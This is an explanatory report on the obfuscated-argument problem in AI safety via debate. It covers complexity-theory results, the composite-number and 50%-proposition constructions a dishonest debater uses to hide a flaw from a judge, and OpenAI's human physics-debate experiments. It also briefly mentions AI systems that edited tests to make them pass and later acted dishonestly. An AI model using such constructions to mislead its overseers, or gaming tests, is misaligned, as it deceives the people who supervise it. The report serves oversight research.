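# Obfuscated arguments in debate: flaws that neither side can efficiently find

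## How debate is meant to help a judge, and why truth was expected to win

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a human or a weaker model decides which side has won, and the verdict serves as a training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It rests on the hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. A major obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few flawed steps that neither debater can find with a reasonable amount of work.

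Something like debate is needed because of how AI systems learn. In much of their training, a system attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the system becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Scoring is easy when the task has a numerical answer or when automatic tests can run the code. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many decisions with several plausible options, as well as unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing whichever looks most surprising. Even an expert would find the finished paper very hard to grade, and a grader who cannot tell sound work from work that only looks sound will reward both.

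Bad grading can have serious consequences. Li and colleagues point out that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments often learn to edit the tests so that the tests always pass, and that some of these systems then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising a system accurately on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided.

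### From a large code change to one checkable fact

Code review shows how a debate might help. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one AI system, the coder, produces a large pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program), and a second, the reviewer, tries to point out flaws in it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces through the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then picks one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code the program relies on), and claims that the library does not behave as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version in the production environment, where the program will run, differs from the documented one.

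At this point a human can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without having to read or understand the pull request.

The human is the judge, who decides the debate but can check only small steps. In some experiments, a weaker AI model takes the human's place. The claim that the pull request is correct depends on smaller claims, or subclaims, such as that a particular function returns the right value on a particular input, and those have subclaims of their own. Together, these claims form an argument tree, which continues down to steps the judge can check. For a large program, the tree would be far too big to read, so recursive debate follows one path down it. One debater divides the disputed claim into subclaims, the debate moves to one of them, and the process repeats until the judge can decide.

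In the basic game that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate. In this report, "the honest debater" means the side that argues for the correct answer and "the dishonest debater" means the side that argues for an incorrect one, whatever their motives.

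The proposal's own example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither side lists the beaches, the weather in February or the merits of Hawaii. A debater who changes position partway, say from Alaska to Hawaii, admits defeat. The proposal assumes debaters trained until they already make the best arguments available, because only then is a single path evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments. The rule against changing position would be odd between people, who learn from each other as they argue.

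A debate procedure should be both complete and sound. It is complete if true claims can win, so when the pull request is correct and the coder knows how to break down the case for it properly, no reviewer can make the coder lose. It is sound if false claims do not win, so when the pull request has a bug, a good reviewer can defeat any defence of it. Soundness alone is not enough, because a procedure that rejected every claim would be sound but useless.

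### The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie

The case for the honest side winning rests on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One reason is that the rules let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, so a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the honest side needs to find only one weak point. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will, in equilibrium (when neither can gain by changing strategy), try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

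Their own evidence was a modest experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels, and used it as the judge. Two debaters saw the full image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could fake a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

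Those results depend on a rule that the dishonest debater must name its false digit at the start. In a second version, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and the honest side's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so having to commit to one digit had put the liar at a considerable disadvantage. The test provides little evidence about long arguments, because both debaters searched through possible moves with full access to the judge, and there were no chains of reasoning in which a flaw could be hard to find.

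Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two debaters describe a photograph of a cat or a dog to a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If one truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, the other has to invent an alternative, such as a blade of grass. The first debater can then reply that grass would continue above or below the spot. After playing informally, Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult for players who knew the game.

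One can also state this expectation as a matter of degree, using truth's persuasive advantage, which is how much more likely a judge is to be convinced by the case for a true answer than by the case for a false one. Completeness and soundness concern what the best strategies can achieve under given rules, whereas the persuasive advantage also depends on the judge and can be measured. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. The share of non-expert human judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. Truth therefore had an advantage, but not a large one, and it was far from guaranteed to win. When a single AI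 expert argued for one answer, true in some sessions and false in others, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

### What a limited judge can decide with help

The guarantee came from an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they require. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number seems to be hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but the question was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. PSPACE contains every problem that a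 computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, so it includes all of P and NP, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems*.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a question q and any statements the debaters have made, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The questions H can decide depend on how many statements it reads.

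| Statements before the verdict | The correct answer is yes if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" above NP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the size of q | "some" and "every" keep alternating, one per statement | PSPACE |

In a debate with one statement, an AI system proposes a solution x and the judge checks it. A second statement lets an opponent respond. The vacation question can be debated in two statements if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice names x, Bob names a better y if there is one, and Alice wins only if x was the best choice. Each further statement lets a debater reply to the previous one.

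The last row is the 2018 theorem. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the correct answer. The proof is short because it is a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating game of this kind, in which the player with the true claim has a winning strategy. Li and colleagues trace the idea to work on alternating Turing machines by Chandra and co-workers in 1981. Debate saves the judge a huge amount of work. If each of 100 statements is a choice between two options, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible debates, and the judge hears only one of them.

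Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes among the numbers 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many lie in each half, and the two counts must add up to seven. She says four in 1–8 and three in 9–16. Bob knows that the second count is wrong and disputes it. Alice splits that range and claims two primes in 9–12 and one in 13–16, and Bob disputes 9–12. She then claims one in 9–10 and one in 11–12, and Bob disputes 9–10. Alice splits once more and has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge, who has so far only added small numbers, sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and Alice loses. This took four halvings for 16 numbers, and it takes n halvings for the numbers up to 2^n.

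At every step, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. With 16 numbers, he can work this out by hand. For numbers up to 2^200, the debate would still take only 200 halvings, but the best exact counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs around 2^100 steps. If Bob could not carry out that count, he would have to guess which half to dispute.

The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving, later described the assumption as too strong, and protocols for debaters with limited computing power have had to give up some of the theorem's scope. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning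 strategy may exist even if no training process finds it. They also doubt that any AI system, however capable, will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as every problem in NP), let alone those of PSPACE. If a system appears to do so, they think it has probably learned regularities in the cases that arise in practice.

The proposal also requires the two sides to be about equally strong, because if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he could not refute. Irving and colleagues planned to ensure this by having one model play both sides. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) argues that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able models, one of them truthful, and develops proof systems that use a single AI system instead.

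### How little the judge has to read

Polynomial time can still be a long time for a human. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a debate the judge has to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debaters' statements together, to decide every case correctly. For a question of n bits, this number is at most O(log n), meaning a constant times log n, for every problem in PSPACE. The same bound holds for a slightly larger class in which the judge also receives a fixed hint for each question length. The judge cannot do much better, because any problem whose answer depends on all n bits of the question requires reading at least log n bits.

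The method is cross-examination, which is easiest to follow on a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two input bits into one output bit. Alice writes down the value of every gate. The question fixes the bits that enter the circuit, so if Alice's final value is wrong, at least one gate's value does not follow from its two inputs. Bob names such a gate. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs, and checks only that gate. If all of Alice's values are correct, Bob cannot name a gate that fails the check.

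Writing a gate's number takes log2(size) bits, where size is the number of gates in the circuit. The other three values take one bit each, so the judge reads at most log2(size) + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2^20 gates, or about a million, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. A circuit a thousand times larger adds only ten more bits.

Those 23 bits measure only what the judge reads. Alice still writes out 1,048,576 gate values, and Bob still has to find the bad one. This is easy for a computer with a circuit of this size, because Bob can check the gates one at a time. The debaters' work is far harder for the hardest problems in PSPACE. The two sides first hold a debate of the 2018 kind. Alice then writes out the computation that the judge would have performed on it, and Bob disputes a single step. This cuts the judge's reading to O(log n) bits, but the first debate still requires players who can always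 find the winning move. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define both debaters as all-powerful, and they leave open whether so little reading would still be enough if the debaters' computing power were limited.

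## What an obfuscated argument is

The results so far depend on debaters who can always find the false count or the faulty gate. An AI system with limited computing power may know that its opponent's conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated argument problem. In debates they ran between people about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Expanding the whole argument tree would expose such an argument as false, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out, but a debate between AI systems with limited computing power may not.

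### The conditions in the 2020 definition

In Barnes and Christiano's account, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, including the one who defends it. A wrong proof that every mathematician accepts for years is a different problem, because nobody disputes its conclusion.

Only a few steps in an obfuscated argument are flawed, but they are enough to make the whole argument invalid. If half the steps were wrong, the honest debater could challenge one at random and have an even chance of exposing an error. The argument is also too large for a naive search, such as checking random steps or taking random turns down the argument tree. If an argument had 20 steps and one flaw, the judge could find the flaw by checking all 20.

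Neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can truthfully say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong. The dishonest debater can insist that the step is right, and will nearly always be correct.

The definition also requires that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that his opponent would have found any flaw in his argument. Suppose that Alice is dishonest and has given an argument of this kind, and that Bob supports the true answer with a long argument that a single error would also invalidate. Alice can respond as Bob did to her argument, by saying that some step is wrong, that she cannot tell which, and that the judge should therefore not trust it. Bob can reply that Alice would have found a flaw by now if there were one, so her failure to name one counts in his favour, but he cannot convince the judge of this.

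Barnes and Christiano list several ways that can happen. Bob's reply may be untrue, because a flaw in his argument would be as hard to find as the one in hers. It may be true without his knowing it. Or he may know it is true but be unable to show it in a debate, for example because he relies on an intuition formed by seeing many similar problems. In each case the judge faces two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error but cannot point to it. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and so is almost every step the judge checks in Alice's.

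### A composite number "shown" to be prime

The standard example uses a composite number, a whole number that is the product of two smaller ones. It works because a computer can determine that a number is composite without finding those smaller numbers.

We can show that 91, which is 7 × 13, is not prime without finding its factors. For any odd prime N, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1, so if 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave 1. 2^12 is 4,096, which is 45 × 91 + 1, so it leaves 1. Since 2^90 is (2^12)^7 × 2^6, it leaves the same remainder as 2^6, which is 64, so 91 is not prime. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their account of the example, refines this idea and runs quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits. They note that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the factors, and the security of the RSA encryption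 system depends on this.

Now let N be the product of two large, secret primes, and let Alice claim that N is prime. Both debaters can run the fast test, so both know that she is wrong. Any composite number has a divisor between 2 and its square root, so Alice only has to argue that N has no divisor in that range. She splits the range into two intervals and makes a separate claim for each, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because only the smaller of the two primes lies in the range. If N were 91, the range would be 2 to 9 and the intervals could be 2 to 5 and 6 to 9. Bob would see at once that the second contains 7.

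With a large N, Bob cannot tell which interval contains a divisor. In Barnes and Christiano's example, Alice, the dishonest debater, places the cut where the debaters think a factor is about equally likely to lie on either side, so Bob can only guess. She then cuts the interval he chooses in the same way, and so on. After 20 cuts, the chance that Bob has picked an interval containing a divisor every time is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. A single wrong choice takes the debate into an interval with no divisor, and everything Alice says from then on is true. The judge eventually checks one candidate, finds that it does not divide N, and decides for Alice.

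Bob cannot do better by thinking harder about which interval to dispute, unless he can factor N. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, which is 2,048 bits long, so its smaller prime factor is below 2^1024. If Bob had a reliable way of choosing the false half, and so of finding the flaw in Alice's argument, he could use it to factor N without any debate, because 1,024 correct choices would leave him with the factor.

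How hard it is to find a factor depends on the number and the date. In September 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number and the largest RSA challenge number factored so far. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that a 2,048-bit number would take roughly 10^10 times as much effort, assuming no better algorithms and no sufficiently powerful quantum computer. Trying candidates one by one would have been hopeless even for RSA-260, since more than 10^129 lie below its square root, but known factoring algorithms are enormously faster. So an argument with a huge tree is obfuscated only if the debaters also lack a shortcut to the flaw. An interval argument about RSA-260 that would have been obfuscated in August 2026 no longer is, because anyone can look up the factor.

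*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) represents an AI system's knowledge as an oracle, a black box that can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to a question in one step. The oracle returns "I don't know" whenever it is asked whether a particular interval contains a factor, but Alice writes "no" for each interval. Almost all her answers are true, but she is dishonest in claiming to know them. If she divides the whole range up to N into many intervals, at most two of her answers are false, and Bob has to check every answer.

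Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate. Bob's own case is a proof that the primality test works, and it has two steps. The first is that a lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. Bob might well persuade the judge that finding a mistake in such a proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is sound, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor is no evidence that N is prime. The example therefore meets every condition except the one about the judge. Barnes and Christiano also expect that a debate's designers could recognise and forbid such arguments. They offered the physics arguments from their experiments as harder cases.

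Factoring is also extreme because it allows no partial success. If Bob did twice as much work on a 2,048-bit number, he would still almost certainly not find a factor. A comment in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* contrasts factoring with requests to find the best example of something. There, Alice gives the best answer she has found in the time available, and she may know that more work would turn up a better one. This is a weak form of obfuscation, and Bob can often overcome it with a larger budget.

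### Splitting a false claim with 50% propositions

The flaw in the factoring example is hard to find because of a special fact about numbers, but Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending an answer that may be false. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, applying the same recipe to each of these two claims. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected false claims that, used as assumptions, make a false answer easy to defend.

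Their version in formal logic shows exactly where the error goes. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Let F be the false claim that Alice has to defend, and let A be some unrelated proposition that is 50% likely to be true. Alice makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

Together, (1) and (2) prove F, which is false, so one of them must be false. If A is true, then (2) is false, and if A is false, then (1) is false. Neither Alice nor Bob knows which one is false.

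She now defends each claim with a fresh 50% proposition, B for the first and C for the second:

- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A
- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

Again the reasoning is valid. Claims (1.1) and (1.2) prove (1), and claims (2.1) and (2.2) prove (2). There are four cases to check.

| Case | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
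|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

If A is true, (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because each is an implication that ends in A. "A implies F" is then false. If C is also true, (2.1) is false, because its first part is true and its second part is false. If C is false, (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false, because (2.2) is then an implication from a true claim to a false one. If A is false, similar reasoning shows that the false leaf is (1.1) or (1.2). Each of the four cases has a probability of one quarter, so each leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

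The awkward form of (1.2) ensures that a true claim always divides into two true subclaims, and a false claim into one true and one false. If A is false, the tree therefore has exactly one false leaf, however many times Alice repeats the step. If she used the simpler subclaims B and "B implies A", B might be false even when A is true, and the tree would contain extra false leaves for Bob to find.

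Ten levels of splitting produce 2^10 = 1,024 leaves. If the judge checks 100 different leaves at random, the chance of finding the false one is 100/1,024, or 9.8%. The judge needs 512 checks for an even chance of finding it, and each further level doubles that number. A recursive debate that follows one random path to the bottom reaches the false leaf once in 1,024 attempts on average.

If asking is the only way to learn whether a leaf is true, a cleverer search would not help. Li and colleagues prove this for a very favourable set-up, in which an honest Bob works with the judge, sees the whole tree, chooses each check based on the earlier ones and may question Alice as much as he likes. Their bound uses a number ρ (rho), which measures how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn a claim. For a claim that needs both of its two subclaims to be true, ρ is 2. However Bob and the judge choose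 m checks in a tree of depth d, there is a false version of the argument for which their probability of acceptance differs from that for the true version by at most m/ρ^d. With 100 checks at depth 10, this is 100/1,024 again. To be right 90% of the time on both versions, they would need at least 820 checks (0.8 × 1,024, rounded up).

If Bob and the judge make only 100 checks on this tree's 1,024 leaves, there must be some leaf that they examine with a probability of at most 100/1,024, and the flaw could be there. That one flaw is enough to make the argument fail because the argument is conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any step fails. If the conclusion instead depended on a large majority among many subclaims, a false conclusion would require many false subclaims, and random checks would soon find one.

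The flaw is hard to find for a different reason in each example. Bob cannot find the false interval because nobody knows a fast way to factor, though someone might discover one. The limit that Li and colleagues proved holds however much computing power the debaters have, but only if human judgement is a black box and the judge gets a different question at every leaf.

To use the logical construction, Alice also needs suitable propositions. If Bob could find out whether A is true, he would know which half of the tree contains the error, and nine more such answers would lead him to the false leaf. So Alice must split on propositions that neither debater can settle, while the judge must still be able to check the leaves. The logic does not guarantee that a real question offers ten levels of such propositions. Another comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point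 that the error has to be spread thinly over many leaves, which is easy for prime numbers but may often be difficult elsewhere.

### Gallops, stalling and hidden flaws

Several familiar debating tactics also overwhelm an honest opponent, but the honest side knows more in those cases, and simpler remedies work.

The best known is the Gish gallop. Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, used the name for public debates in which a creationist speaks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes far more errors than a scientist can answer. The name refers to Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research, according to the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) in the United States. Part of the trouble is that errors take longer to correct than to make. In one of Scott's examples, a debater quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould as saying that the fossil record does not support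 gradual evolution, and presents this as proof that evolution did not happen. The debater needs only one sentence to do this, but the scientist has to explain that Gould was talking about the rate of evolution and that a famous name does not settle a scientific question.

A gallop contains many errors, and a well-prepared opponent can identify each of them but lacks the time to rebut them all. Scott therefore recommended a narrower format, with ten minutes on a single topic, five for a rebuttal and two for a reply. Recursive debate narrows the dispute much further, because Bob has to expose only one false claim, however many others there are. This rule helps little against an obfuscated argument, because Bob does not know which claim to pick.

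Stalling uses up the judge's patience. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies stalling in a simple mathematical model where the world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each argument truthfully reveals one number. The judge updates correctly on each piece of evidence but can process only 2N pieces, N from each side.

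Suppose the true answer is 1 and the dishonest debater argues for 0. Kovařík and Carey modify the question by multiplying the answer by a factor that depends on two additional numbers, x and y. The factor is 0 if x is exactly 1 and y is not, and otherwise it is 1. A randomly chosen number has essentially no chance of being exactly 1, so at first the judge can ignore the factor. The dishonest debater then reveals that x is 1. This is an "unlikely problem", and the judge's estimate drops to 0. The honest debater has to reveal that y is 1 too, an "equally unlikely fix". This restores the estimate but leaves one round fewer. A question with d such pairs lets the dishonest debater waste d rounds, and if a fix requires k numbers instead of one, the honest debater needs k rounds to answer a single distraction.

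The exchange about the passport in the vacation debate had roughly this form. Nobody needs to say anything false, and the honest debater knows the right reply to every distraction, so more time solves the problem. Kovařík and Carey show that if the answer depends on no more than N of the numbers, either debater can reveal all of those numbers and the debate reaches the true answer. Both debaters in their model see the whole world. Extra rounds would help Bob against an obfuscated argument only if they covered a large part of the tree.

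To the judge, a flaw that one debater knows about and conceals looks more like obfuscation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. According to Robert Caro's biography, Moses used a few well-placed phrases to give himself enormous power, and the legislators who sponsored and passed the laws did not realise it. As in an obfuscated argument, readers missed a few decisive passages in a long text, but Moses knew where those passages were. An opponent with the same legal skill could have pointed them out. Debate between two equally capable AI systems is meant to provide such an opponent, on the assumption that each side knows what the other knows.

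Barnes and Christiano's rules also include a form of cross-examination, meant to stop debaters from staying vague until they see where the opponent will attack. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved to. A dishonest debater must then either settle all the details in advance, which gives the honest debater a fixed argument to attack, or risk giving inconsistent answers that the opponent can show to the judge.

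This works badly against an obfuscated argument because Alice can answer every question consistently. In the logical example, she asserts that every claim in the tree is true, and they could all be true together if F were true. In the factoring example, every copy of her would say that every interval is empty. Settling all the details gives Bob a fixed argument to examine, but he still does not know where the flaw is.

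### Knowing that a conclusion is false without knowing why

Bob's position may sound irrational, because he accepts nearly every step as very likely true, agrees that the steps prove the conclusion, and still rejects the conclusion. Philosophers have discussed a similar situation since *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) described a scholar who believes every statement in their new book. Readers have found mistakes in all of the scholar's earlier books, so the scholar also believes, and says in the preface, that at least one statement in the new book is false. Each belief seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

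Makinson's tentative solution distinguishes between each of the author's beliefs being rational on its own and the whole set being rational. The example establishes only the first, which is surprising but not contradictory. Makinson acknowledged the unwelcome consequence that the author's set of beliefs is not rational, and that the author would have to change some of them to make it so. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), a doctoral dissertation, argues instead that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not a set that the person knows to be inconsistent.

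Bob does know it, so on the dissertation's view he cannot rationally believe all of Alice's steps while denying her conclusion. He can avoid this difficulty by using probabilities instead of beliefs. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, he gives each leaf a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true and gives the claim that all of them are true a probability of zero. These numbers are consistent because he knows that exactly one leaf is false. He must not multiply the probabilities as if the leaves were independent, since that would give Alice's argument a (1,023/1,024)^1,024, or about 37%, chance of being sound.

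Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, similarly concluded that in uncertain reasoning generally, the rule for combining separately justified conclusions into one joint conclusion is unreliable. Barnes and Christiano had to allow for this in their debate rules, so they let Bob make one estimate conditional on another. If he could only give separate probabilities, he would have to say 50% for A and 50% for "A implies F", and the judge might conclude that F has some chance of being true. With a conditional estimate, he can say that A is 50% likely and that if A is true, the chance that A implies F is zero.

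The preface differs from an obfuscated argument in two ways. A history book with one wrong date can still be a good history book, but one false leaf destroys Alice's case. Also, the book's author expects an error because of past experience, and this might be the first book without one. In the factoring example, Bob has a calculation showing that N is composite, which would be just as convincing if Alice had never said anything.

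Such independent grounds make it reasonable to reject a conclusion without naming the bad premise. A reader can rightly reject a page of algebra that ends in 1 = 2 before finding the line that divides by zero. If valid steps lead from the premises to a conclusion that is certainly false, at least one premise is false. When the evidence against the conclusion is weaker, the reader has to compare it with the evidence for all the premises together, because a long list of premises can be less credible than its weakest member.

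Everyone knows that 1 is not 2, but a judge who needs a debate to settle a question does not already know the answer, and has to rely on the debaters for grounds to reject an argument. Bob's statement that some step must be wrong is true and well founded, but Alice can say the same about a correct argument of his. If the judge always accepted this objection, a dishonest debater could defeat any long argument for a true claim, and the debate would not be complete. If the judge always required the objector to name the faulty step, obfuscated arguments would win, and the debate would not be sound.

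## The human debate experiments that exposed the problem

Barnes and Christiano encountered this dilemma in debates between people about physics. *Writeup*, an early 2020 progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for better debate rules. The rules were supposed to let a judge who knew little physics get correct answers from two people who knew much more. By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano published their update, the team had rules against most of the dishonest tactics it had seen, but none against obfuscated arguments.

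The human debaters stood in for AI systems. If a layperson pays a physicist for answers that look good, the physicist has little reason to be careful about anything the layperson cannot check. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that rules that rewarded such experts for honesty might also work for AI systems, and that failure with people would be a bad sign.

### Puzzles that lay judges get wrong

The questions came mainly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles by L. C. Epstein that require careful thought but little mathematics. The team wanted questions that the debaters could answer reliably and that attentive judges often got wrong, with no single decisive argument for the right answer. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation. A few other questions turned out to be underspecified,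 which the team discovered when it wrote the dishonest case and found it quite reasonable.

One favourite concerned melting ice. A Physics Forums user called neorich gives a version with three baths filled to the brim, each with an iceberg floating in it. The first iceberg contains an air bubble, the second some unfrozen water and the third a railway spike. According to the book, when the icebergs melt, the water level stays the same in the first two baths and falls in the third. It falls because the spike displaces its own weight in water while it floats with the ice, but only its own volume once it sinks.

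neorich accepted the answers for the second and third baths but thought that the level in the first should fall too. The air in the bubble has weight, so the iceberg must displace a little extra water to carry it, and when the ice melts the air escapes. This argument leaves out the atmosphere, which also pushes the iceberg up slightly. The bubble makes the iceberg bigger, so the iceberg displaces more air, and the extra lift equals the weight of the air in the bubble (if that air is as dense as the air outside). The bubble therefore does not push the iceberg any deeper. Someone can understand floating ice quite well and still miss this.

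At first, the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged the debates by reading the transcripts. The team planned to compare these judges with others who had seen no arguments, or only a single explanation that might be right or wrong. It dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and who spent about an hour on a question, but the debates still did not work reliably.

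The team then set a higher standard, under which judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. A failure to meet this target would show up quickly, while a small statistical advantage over a baseline takes many debates to measure. From then on, the researchers tested rules mostly among themselves. They ran debates, worked out how the dishonest side was avoiding defeat, changed the rules and tried again.

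They still needed outside judges for some debates. Workers recruited through Positly, an online service, judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive. Barnes and Christiano describe a screening test in which candidates had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one question wrong in a physics quiz much easier than the debate questions. The quiz kept out people who might have answered the debate questions correctly without a debate.

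Debaters also argued about the wording of the puzzles, so the team appointed a "question-definer" to rule on what each question meant. This person knew about as much physics as a judge and could read similar puzzles to learn which simplifications were normal, but saw neither the debate nor the answer.

### A rule for each dishonest tactic

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid answering. In one exchange about the iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges had trouble tracking which points each side had answered.

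The team responded by structuring the debate into rounds. In the 2019 version, each debater made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then wrote objections to the other's argument, which the other debater could concede or challenge. One of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

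Structured rounds left room for misleading framing. Alice, again the dishonest debater, could break a problem down in an unhelpful way and make only true claims within that framework, leaving Bob with no false claim to attack. So the team added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything the debaters had said in that round. Bob could take the debate to that question and explain why Alice's claims did not support her answer. The team also stopped asking whether claims were true, which is unclear for a claim such as "the king of France is bald", and instead asked which of two answers was better.

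Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She correctly says that three are no greater than 5, then says that two lie "between 5 and 10". If Bob objects that only 7 lies between 5 and 10, she can say she was including 5. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she can say she was excluding it. Each reply works if the judge sees only one part of the argument.

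The same thing happened with the iceberg. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, more of it may be under water afterwards, but the total displaced water has not increased. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack. Bob could try to explain this to the judge, but a 250-character explanation did not work reliably.

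Cross-examining a saved copy of Alice takes away this freedom. Bob asks the copy, which cannot tell where he will attack, whether "displacement" covers the air. If it answers "only the ice", Bob attacks the step from greater displacement to spilt water. If it answers "ice and air", he attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If it gives different answers when he repeats the question, he shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination also extends the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably larger. This again requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

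Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters needed substitutes. One was to backtrack if Alice's answer surprised Bob. The debate went back to the point where she had first used the term, and he could change his later moves. Another was to have one of Alice's teammates answer for her. The teammate had seen the debate only up to the original statement, which gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant.

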